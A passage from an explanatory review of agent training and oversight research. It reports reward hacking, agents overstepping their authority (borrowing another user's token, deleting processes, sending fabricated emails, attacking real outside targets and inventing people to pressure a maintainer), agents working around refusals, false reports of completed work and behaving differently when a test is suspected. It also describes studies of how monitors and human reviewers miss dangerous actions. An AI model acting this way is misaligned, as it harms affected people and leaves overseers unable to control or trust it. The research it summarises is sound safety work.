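The gain on BrowseComp shrinks when the single agent has a better harness. The single agent's score rose to 74.9 per cent when the harness discarded the history of tool calls to free up context, which reduced the gain from sub-agents to 3.5 points, compared with 17.8 in the table. Part of the benefit may therefore come from giving each sub-agent a short context of its own. Moonshot designed the tasks in its own test to reward parallel work, so the gain there is weak evidence of a gain on ordinary jobs.

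The time savings were larger. On WideSearch, the version with sub-agents needed a third of the time a single agent took to reach the same score, falling to less than a quarter at the highest scores. Like the accuracy figures, this result combines the effect of having sub-agents with the effect of training. Separating the two would require testing an orchestrator that could start the same sub-agents but had not been trained to do so.

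Sub-agents also make a run harder to supervise. They pass back only the relevant results, which keeps the orchestrator's context short, but a person who reads only the orchestrator's trace can't see how a sub-agent reached its answer.

### Rewards without the work

An orchestrator rewarded for starting sub-agents can collect the reward by starting many that have nothing useful to do, which *Kimi K2.5* calls "spurious parallelism". Moonshot added a reward for completed subtasks to prevent this, but an orchestrator could collect that too by handing out trivial subtasks. Reducing both rewards to zero is probably the stronger protection. *Kimi K2.5* does not measure how often spurious parallelism occurred. Ye and colleagues did measure the effect of a flawed reward, the one for fewer calls, which almost stopped a model from using tools.

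Moonshot found that models trained under a strict token limit often still cut their reasoning short when they later had more room. It now alternates between training with and without the limit, and applies the limit only to problems that the model already solves often enough. When Moonshot tried this on Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model, its output became 25 to 30 per cent shorter with little effect on scores. The model also repeated its checks less often, which may be a drawback in an agent that deletes files.

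Partial credit can have more influence than its size suggests. *Agent World Model* (2026) uses a language model, with help from code, to judge completed runs. A completed task earns 1, a partly completed one 0.1 and anything else 0. (A tool call in the wrong format ends the run immediately with a negative reward.) The training method, GRPO, divides r − r̄ by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, which magnifies small differences when no attempt succeeds:

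| Eight attempts at a task | Signal for a complete attempt | Signal for a partial attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 complete, 3 partial, 3 fail | +1.7 | −0.5 |
| 0 complete, 3 partial, 5 fail | None | +1.3 |

On a task that the agent can't yet finish, training therefore reinforces partial work almost as strongly as it reinforces full success on other tasks. This helps if the partial work is a real step towards the goal. If the judge scores a confident but empty report as partial work, training will reinforce such reports just as strongly.

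No type of grader avoids these problems entirely. *GLM-5* notes that fixed rules are precise but cover only what a developer can express as a rule. A model trained to predict scores gives steady results, but the agent can learn to exploit superficial patterns that raise its score. Language models that write out an evaluation are harder to exploit but less consistent. Z.ai combines all three when it trains GLM-5 for general use. For some command-line tasks, it also has an agent check the environments for shortcuts before training begins. Such precautions reduce the risk, but METR detected cheating in a finished OpenAI model, which shows that the behaviour can survive a developer's training.

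### Dependence on the harness

An agent that practises with one set of tools may learn habits that fail with another. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher* argues that imitation is especially prone to this because traces record particular versions of tools and become less useful as the tools change. It claims that reinforcement learning adapts better because the agent can explore many strategies and learn from the ones that work. The claim is plausible, but Moonshot was describing its own agent, which it had trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can also make an agent dependent on one harness if the agent practises only there.

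Kuaishou therefore has agents attempt the same task in several harnesses during training, including Claude Code, OpenCode and SWE-agent, so that the model has less reason to rely on the commands or message formats of one. The company says this produces skills that transfer. To test that, it would have to train one model in a single harness and another in several, then compare them in a harness that neither had used.

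Changing the harness can alter a model's results considerably, even without further training. When the harness hid all tool results except those from the five most recent rounds, GLM-5's accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 55.3 to 62.0 per cent, a smaller gain than Kimi K2.5 made when its harness discarded old tool calls. These gains don't show how much skill a model loses outside the harness it trained in, so anyone who plans to use a different harness has to test the model in it.

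## Tests of whether agents keep to what they were asked to do

An agent that completes long tasks can still be a poor choice for unsupervised work. It may take actions the user never authorized, guess what an unclear request means when it should ask, or report work it hasn't done. Training an agent to finish more tasks can make these faults worse, because an agent that gives up less easily runs into more limits and may not stop at them.

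Researchers usually test whether an agent stays within its authority by giving it a task it can't finish by permitted means and counting how often it oversteps. They test its honesty by comparing its final message with what it did. Many of the results appear in system cards, the reports that developers publish on a new model's abilities and risks.

### Overeager actions in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic first measured overeager behaviour across a range of settings in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Staff had noticed the problem while using early versions of the model. In one case, somebody asked the agent to propose a code change on GitHub, but the agent wasn't logged in. It found an access token that it knew belonged to another user and used that instead of asking. In another, it thought one process it had started was broken, so it shut down every process the user was running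 on that system. These cases come from hundreds of staff observations. They show that the behaviour happens in ordinary engineering work, but not how often.

Anthropic then gave Opus 4.6 impossible desktop tasks. When the model was asked to forward an email that didn't exist, it sometimes wrote the email itself, with made-up contents, and sent it. When it was asked to label an issue in a repository that didn't exist, it created both the repository and the issue. It did this sort of thing more often than earlier models, even when its instructions discouraged it. But it was slightly less likely than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, to take the blatant shortcuts that Anthropic had planted, such as using somebody's login details.

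Instructions worked better on impossible coding tasks, where Opus 4.6 cheated on 50 per cent of tasks by default and 23 per cent when prompted to avoid tricks and to say if the task was unreasonable. In a separate set of more than a hundred realistic coding scenarios, it was more careful than Opus 4.5 about destructive actions such as overwriting a colleague's work. Opus 4.6 had therefore become more careful with code but more overeager on a desktop, so a good result with one kind of tool is weak evidence of how a model will behave with another.

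Later Anthropic models seem to have improved. *Claude Opus 4.6*, an online summary comparing that model with Claude Mythos Preview, reports that destructive actions on live systems fell from 8.2 per cent for Opus 4.6 to 0.8 per cent for Mythos Preview. But it gives cheating rates for Opus 4.6 of 45 and 37.5 per cent, while the model's original system card gives 50 and 23, so the test has probably changed. Percentages from different cards are hard to compare, even for the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports "no new concerning alignment properties".

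### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with the company's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One test begins just after an automated reviewer has refused an action. Sol repeated the action or tried to get around the refusal in 5 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. In a similar test, the agent instead received a warning from the software it was using, such as an access-denied error. Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. Both models may have respected the reviewer's refusal more because it included an instruction not to try anything similar, which an ordinary error message doesn't.

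OpenAI built both tests after it finished training Astra, so the model couldn't have been trained on them. It tested the model without the safeguards that its products include.

Another set of tests put the models in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files. Every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which sets when the agent must stop and ask the user, such as before a purchase. Users get the policy by default.

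| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended harmful outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

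The policy more than halved Sol's overall rate but hardly changed Astra's, which was already low. It helped most with transactions, where it is obvious when to ask. Data leaks are harder to prevent this way, perhaps because an agent that doesn't realise a file is confidential has no reason to ask about it. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks difficult, so the rates are higher than they would be in ordinary office work.

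To get an estimate closer to real use, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had each model produce the next stretch of work, with another model simulating the tools. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, the kind a reasonable user would strongly object to, in 34 tasks for Astra and 73 for Sol. At Astra's rate of about one task in 1,600, a company running 10,000 similar tasks a day could expect about six flags daily. In one flagged task, the user had asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that fixes failing tests. Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off approval for its individual actions.

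Astra also had fewer minor flags (13.6 per cent of tasks against 19.5), but more flags for searching for login details. The overall improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the monitor could have missed some of Astra's misbehaviour. OpenAI identified misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning, and the card also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour there.

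### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not, because the model had failed to meet its safety standard. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model also gave users less accurate accounts of what it had done.

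GPT-6.1 Astra had become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. But the model would continue without asking permission and sometimes used outside services when this could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain said it was difficult to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within limits.

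The public evidence for this is thin, because the press accounts draw on one Wall Street Journal report and give no failure rates. Nobody outside OpenAI can therefore tell how much worse GPT-6.1 Astra was than GPT-6 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model involved in a training incident earlier that month. OpenAI intends to look for the cause and to reward the correct behaviour in further training. It will keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

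### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found much more serious overstepping. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions, across 10 runs, in which agents targeted real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

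| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

One agent took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained effort. Agents could also find and use what earlier agents had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. For these reasons, 9 runs out of 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this again.

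The setup made overstepping easier. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous hacking. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe the exercise had no permitted solution. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents under these conditions attacked real targets, but AISI had not expected anything so severe.

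In September, AISI published results from simulated exercises, in which no action could reach a real system. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on a software project outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs. The rate was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on a smaller set. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off for these tests too.

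This seems to contradict OpenAI's finding that Astra keeps within its limits better than Sol. In one of OpenAI's tests, which also used very hard security exercises, Sol attacked a planted target outside its assignment in 55.4 per cent of runs and Astra never did. But the temptations differed, because OpenAI put its target next to the exercise, while AISI's simulations gave the agent apparent access to the whole internet. AISI's figure also counts completed attacks, so it may partly reflect Astra's greater skill. OpenAI warns that Astra's zero rate in its test doesn't show that the model would respect every limit.

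Clear limits help agents keep to their assignments. In an early round of AISI's simulations, described in OpenAI's system card, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In some runs of the later tests, Astra still carried on after being told that anything not listed was out of bounds. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was outside its scope but went ahead because the action seemed harmless or nobody had expressly forbidden it.

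These rates don't apply to ordinary use. The public can't get the models in the configurations AISI used in July, and AISI knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. Few office tasks resemble a nearly impossible hacking exercise. However, the filters missing from those configurations are designed to detect cyberattacks, not to stop an agent from emailing the wrong customer or borrowing a colleague's access token, so switching them on gives little protection against everyday overstepping.

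### Asking or guessing

An agent can also overstep by guessing what the user meant. Anthropic describes a user who typed "cancel my job" on a shared computing system. The agent searched the list of running jobs and tried to delete the one with the most similar name without asking the user first, even though the job could have belonged to somebody else.

Asking for permission is useful only if the agent waits for an answer. In AISI's early simulations, Astra often asked for it (81 per cent) but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27 per cent). In some of those cases it had recognised that the messages were automated. A harness that followed IMDA's advice and refused the action by default when nobody answered would prevent this.

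Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, studied when people step in without being asked. Twenty participants each worked with an agent to complete ten standard web tasks and ten of their own choice. The resulting dataset, CowCorpus, contains 400 sessions and more than 4,200 actions by agents and people. On average, people took 1.6 of the 8.7 steps in a standard task and 0.9 of the 7.0 steps in one they chose.

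People stepped in to correct errors, help with awkward web pages, and state preferences they had left out. Someone who asked the agent to buy toothpaste, for instance, might not think to name a brand until the agent picked the wrong one. This limits how much an agent can learn by asking all its questions at the start, since the user may not yet know what is missing from the request.

Guo and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups by how they supervised:

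- Hands-off users rarely stepped in at all.
- Hands-on users stepped in often, and control passed back and forth between them and the agent.
- Collaborative users made short corrections, usually earlier in the task, and then handed control back.
- Takeover users stepped in rarely and late, and tended to finish the task themselves.

The researchers set their sorting method to produce four groups, and with only 20 people the boundaries are uncertain. Still, the differences suggest that no single rule for when to ask will suit everybody.

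The researchers then trained models to predict at each step whether the user was about to intervene, which users did at about one step in seven. An agent could use such predictions to decide when to ask the user. The next table gives two scores, both from 0 to 1. F1 is higher when a model catches more interventions with fewer false alarms, and the timing score is lower when alarms come too early.

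| Predictor | Steps predicted correctly | F1 for interventions | Timing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never expects the user to step in | 85.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Always expects the user to step in | 14.7% | 0.257 | 0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1% | 0.231 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.1% | 0.286 | 0.262 |
| Gemma 27B, before training | 23.9% | 0.264 | 0.187 |
| Gemma 27B, after training | 85.3% | 0.302 | 0.303 |

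The paper reports an improvement of 61.4 to 63.4 per cent over the untrained models, meaning percentage points of accuracy, from a very low starting point. After training, the best model was exactly as accurate as a rule that always predicts no intervention, though it did better on the other two measures. Its small lead over Claude and Gemini could be due to chance, because users intervened at only about 37 steps in the test.

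Sixteen people tried an agent that asked for input only when a trained model predicted that they would step in. Their ratings averaged 36.8 per cent higher than those for the earlier version. Guo and colleagues attribute the gain entirely to the predictions, since nothing else about the agent had changed. But twelve of the sixteen had never used the earlier version, and the other four knew they were trying a new one, so differences between raters or their expectations could explain some of the gain.

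A model trained to predict when users will step in can miss moments when they should. If a user overlooks a mistake and doesn't intervene, a model trained on that session learns that the agent didn't need to ask. Guo and colleagues left hands-off users out of the training data because they never stepped in. An agent that learned from their behavior would never ask them anything, however risky the action.

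### False reports of finished work

A false claim in an agent's final message can hide any other fault. OpenAI's test of coding agents measures such claims most directly, by counting misleading statements about completed actions, access to tools, checks and work supposedly still running in the background. GPT-5.6 Sol made these statements four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a simpler test, the task required a web search but the search tool was unavailable. Sol omitted this fact ten times as often as Astra did.

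OpenAI chose coding tasks likely to elicit misleading responses and left out the standard instructions that discourage them in its products. The ratios therefore show that Astra is more honest than Sol under these conditions, but not how often users would receive false reports. The simulation of staff coding tasks comes closer to measuring that. The monitor raised minor flags on 13.6 per cent of Astra's tasks, for faults that include overstated confidence and exaggerated claims of success. Because these flags also cover other faults, false reports that the monitor flagged as minor must have occurred in a smaller share of tasks.

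Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, published rates at which models falsified data labels in a simulated research project. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36 of 100. When questioned afterwards, Astra sometimes repeated the false claim or failed to correct it. This supports Zhu and Cai's view that a model's own account is not enough.

Results can depend on the test method. Anthropic compared Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 on conversations from its website and app that users had rated or automated filters had flagged, and Opus 4.6 more often misrepresented how much it had finished. Anthropic then had both models respond at the point where older models had misbehaved in past conversations, and Opus 4.6 did better. Neither sample represents ordinary conversations, and the second test can't measure whether a model would have asked a question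 or used a tool earlier than the older model did. During training, Anthropic also saw Opus 4.6 declare a programming task complete when only some of the tests had passed.

### Models that recognise a test

These results mean less if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. In OpenAI's simulation of staff coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed this suspicion in 9.6 per cent of tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original work. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed suspicion, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This is only partly reassuring, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down, as Anthropic found with Opus 4.6.

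When Anthropic suppressed the patterns inside Opus 4.6 that correspond to awareness of being tested, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card. Because Anthropic changed the awareness itself, this is better evidence of cause and effect than comparing runs in which a model happened to mention a test with runs in which it did not. The result suggests that tests make this model look somewhat safer than it is.

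Apollo Research found that Astra stated awareness of being tested in 41.1 per cent of runs at one reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. Because of this, and because it had tested the model for only three days, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

An agent that suspects it is in a test may also attack targets it would otherwise leave alone, because it thinks nobody is real. In that case, AISI's simulations would exaggerate the danger. AISI doesn't yet know how far this affected Astra, which often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. But in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they overstepped, so an agent that believes nothing is real could still harm real people.

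## Experiments with people supervising agents

If an agent oversteps its instructions or reports work it hasn't done, a supervisor who notices may still prevent the harm. Researchers measure how often people notice by planting errors in an agent's work, or choosing tasks on which the agent makes its own errors, and counting how many the supervisors catch. These experiments measure r, the share of harmful actions that a reviewer stops, whose value theorists can only assume.

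### One dangerous command per session

The largest experiment appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which explains why the company was replacing most permission prompts in its coding agent with an automated reviewer. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on a coding task in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the prompt's text had changed.

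The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that the reviewer allowed. Subtraction gives the rest:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
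| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A harness that required approval from both the reviewer and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the reviewer stopped alone. If their mistakes were unrelated, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed. They caught six, so the commands that got past the reviewer also seem to have been harder for people to recognise. Adding a person as a second check does little to prevent this kind of error.

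The experiment also measured approval fatigue. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed the same. In the earlier example, where a harmful action destroys 1,000 minutes of work and a question takes half a minute, asking a fresh tester is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 0.29 per cent, and asking a tired tester is worthwhile if it is above 1 per cent.

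Fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, since testers missed about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early in a session. In Turan's simulation, reviewers catch everything at first and never catch less than 20 per cent, so even the most tired ones do better than these testers did when fresh. The decline may also have causes other than fatigue, because Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when the dangerous command appeared, and people who click through prompts quickly may be more likely to reach the fiftieth.

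With so many testers, chance adds only about two percentage points of uncertainty in either direction to the 13.6 per cent, but the study's design is a greater source of doubt. Anthropic sells the product it tested and published the result to support a change to that product. The testers had no project of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, though knowing that somebody was evaluating them may have made them more careful. In real use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, but most of those requests are probably harmless.

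The experiment tested only one kind of error, a command that looks dangerous to anyone who reads it properly. Supervisors working on their own project might know that a harmless-looking deletion would remove a colleague's unfinished work. The testers had little such knowledge, so the experiment took away one of the main advantages a person can have over an automated reviewer.

Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the reviewer blocked in this experiment. A reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent but been useless. The reviewer's 89 per cent is good evidence that it recognises obvious danger, but doesn't show how well it tells dangerous commands from safe ones.

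In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post responding to Anthropic's, Willison (2026) accepts that automated review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that the reviewer still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection, and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

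Anthropic acknowledges that the automated reviewer doesn't eliminate risk and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if people pay much more attention when they know the stakes are high, which the experiment didn't test. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would also make automated review the default in most of its Claude apps, although its data came only from Claude Code.

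### When people block more

People did much better in a smaller comparison, Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third wrote rules in advance. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

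The 35 people in the rule-writing group wrote 140 rules, four per person, and faced 245 overreaching actions in total. Of these, 148 went ahead, so the group blocked about 40 per cent. Yan reports that the blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points higher in the group asked to approve each action and 14.5 points higher with the automated reviewer, or about 60 and 54 per cent. All three groups still let the agent complete most of the actions the task required.

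Ordinary users blocked more than four times the share of bad actions that Anthropic's testers did, and did about as well as the automated reviewer they were compared with. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. More than a third of the actions in Yan's simulated day were overreaching, so people had reason to expect them, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Yan's participants had also just judged examples of each kind of action, and they had at most 18 decisions to make. The automated reviewers also differed, and they faced different errors.

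Writing rules in advance could help people avoid fatigue by letting them decide calmly before the work begins, but participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, people approved 133 as they came up, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing them.

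It is unclear why people who wrote rules approved more overreaching actions than people who didn't. They may have assumed that their rules already covered the dangerous cases. Yan compared three complete designs, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of any one feature. The size of the difference between the rule-writing group and the group that approved actions one by one is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8 to 32 points.

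### Checking code that seems to work

A supervisor who lets the agent finish can judge the work as a whole instead of one action at a time. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the task's automatic checks in two, and contained a mistake that the checks did not detect in the other two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

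Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39 per cent). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix it, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. An organisation therefore learns little about whether the work is right by asking supervisors how sure they are.

Time was a better indicator. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also spent 62 per cent of their time on the successful tasks not typing, compared with 43 per cent on the others, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements didn't reliably separate good supervision from bad.

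Programming skill seemed to help participants fix silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of them, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This fits Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's argument that supervising an agent requires knowledge of the work itself. But only six participants were beginners and only seven were advanced.

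Dissanayake and colleagues first interviewed people who said that an obvious failure could jolt them into checking properly. In the experiment, any such effect was brief. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. Overall, participants were no better at fixing silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

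Telling people how they did may work better. Halfway through, the researchers showed participants the results of their first three tasks, including any defects they had missed. The share of silent defects participants fixed then rose from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35. Practice could also explain the improvement, since every participant saw their results and there was no comparison group.

### Reading the trace of a browser agent

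Magentic-UI is a Microsoft Research system in which an agent operates a web browser. The user can edit the agent's plan, approve important actions and take over the browser. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the agent's work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

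In the first study, participants ran several jobs at once and could inspect the full trace, with a description of every action, summaries and screenshots. Of the 31 completed attempts at the three set tasks, 16 ended with a wrong result. One participant believed a log entry that showed the agent adding three items to a restaurant order, but the order contained only two. In another task, the agent had to compare annual passes with daily tickets for an aquarium. In six attempts it couldn't find the price for a child, so it estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them arrived at the right answer.

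Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter displays:

- Flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order, with links to screenshots.
- Citation gave a written justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- Specification listed what the answer had to satisfy and whether it did, along with assumptions the agent had made, such as that a museum member would bring no guests.

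In the second study, participants used these displays to judge finished answers. The full trace was still available.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

The Specification display did best but took the longest. Each display was tested on its own tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants' explanations are more informative than this comparison. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy, because an agent can visit sensible pages in a sensible order and still misread one of them.

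For the third study, the researchers combined Specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption now took the user to the matching text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with this interface and four with the old one. Half of the answers were wrong.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary:

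g = J × (M_new − M_old) / s

M_new and M_old are the averages for the two interfaces, and s is the standard deviation. J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate effects. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For example, participants who recognised a wrong answer took 41 seconds less on average with the new interface. Their times had a standard deviation of about 62 seconds, so the difference is −0.67 standard deviations, or −0.65 after the correction. The minus sign means they were faster.

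| Measure | Old interface | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time when recognising a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The gain in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgements out of 48. The paper's averages imply that both came from participants rejecting fewer right answers. With either interface, participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers. The new interface therefore saved time but did not help participants catch more errors, and those who still misjudged answers were more confident in their mistakes.

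Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared the interface's displays of the requirements by hand but kept the agent's own claims, so a requirement that the agent wrongly considered complete still got a green tick. They suggest that these ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. If so, a tidy display can make an agent's false report more convincing. A tick based on an independent check of the result might have a different effect, but the study didn't test one.

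### Taking part while the agent works

Supervisors can also step in before the work is finished. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of doing this with 48 participants on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided responsibility between the person and the agent, and in how closely they involved the person. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies gave people less of an advantage in stopping such actions once they were visible.

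A plan lets people rule out a bad step in advance, but restricting it to "local branches only" doesn't help a programmer notice later that the agent has selected the wrong local branch. Chen and colleagues found that intervention depended partly on whether people could tell, while the agent was working, that a risky moment required their judgement, so a stop button alone was not enough.

Preventing problems can still matter more than catching them. In a hypothetical example, agents take 40 problematic actions without a plan and 20 with one, and people stop a quarter of them in both cases. The number that get through falls from 30 to 15, even though the supervisors are no better at intervening. Fewer problematic actions also mean fewer chances to observe an intervention, which makes differences in intervention success harder to measure.

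No strategy was best on every measure that participants rated. The clearest differences were in how much participants trusted the agent, and those differences depended on the situation.

People supervising an agent can avoid harm by stopping it whenever it does something unexpected. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested agents on websites with dark patterns, design tricks that push users into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the trick when they supervised the agent, often because they ended the task when the agent surprised them, which kept them safe but left the job unfinished. Watching the agent was also difficult. Eight participants described switching between its written plan and the live screen, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly.

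In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) tried to make supervision easier by slowing the agent down. Their Microsoft Excel system, Pista, first shows the user a plan and an editable list of decisions, such as how to handle missing values. It then pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each pause, the user sees the formula and an explanation, and can ask a question or correct that step alone. If a correction affects later steps, Pista creates a new version of them and keeps the old one for comparison.

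Sixteen people each completed two five-part tasks, one with Pista and one with a version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them.

| Measure | Pista | Version with a summary only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the task completed correctly | 53% | 50% |
| Problems detected per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Points covered when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |
| Average length of a correction or new prompt | 13 words | 28 words |

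Participants understood more of what Pista had done and could correct it with less effort. Twelve of the sixteen felt more ownership of the result. Several said they caught things they would have missed, and one said the walkthrough drew attention to a formatting decision they wouldn't have thought to check. However, the count of problems includes those Pista pointed out, and participants may have given fuller explanations partly because Pista had just explained each step.

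Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires people to take part in decisions as the agent makes them, and that improving review afterwards is not enough. Their results support this only in part. Taking part helped people understand and steer the agent, but the finished spreadsheets were hardly better. The study also compared taking part with a bare summary, so it can't show that taking part is better than reviewing the work afterwards with good tools. Since Pista combines a plan with step-by-step review, the benefit could come from either.

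Pista may also increase trust more than it should. One participant said they trusted it more and so felt less need to check thoroughly, which they saw as an advantage. Less checking would be an advantage if the work had become more reliable, but nearly half of it was still wrong or incomplete.

### Comparing the designs

These experiments measure different things under the name of oversight:

| Study | What people supervised | Who took part | What counted as success |
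|---|---|---|---|
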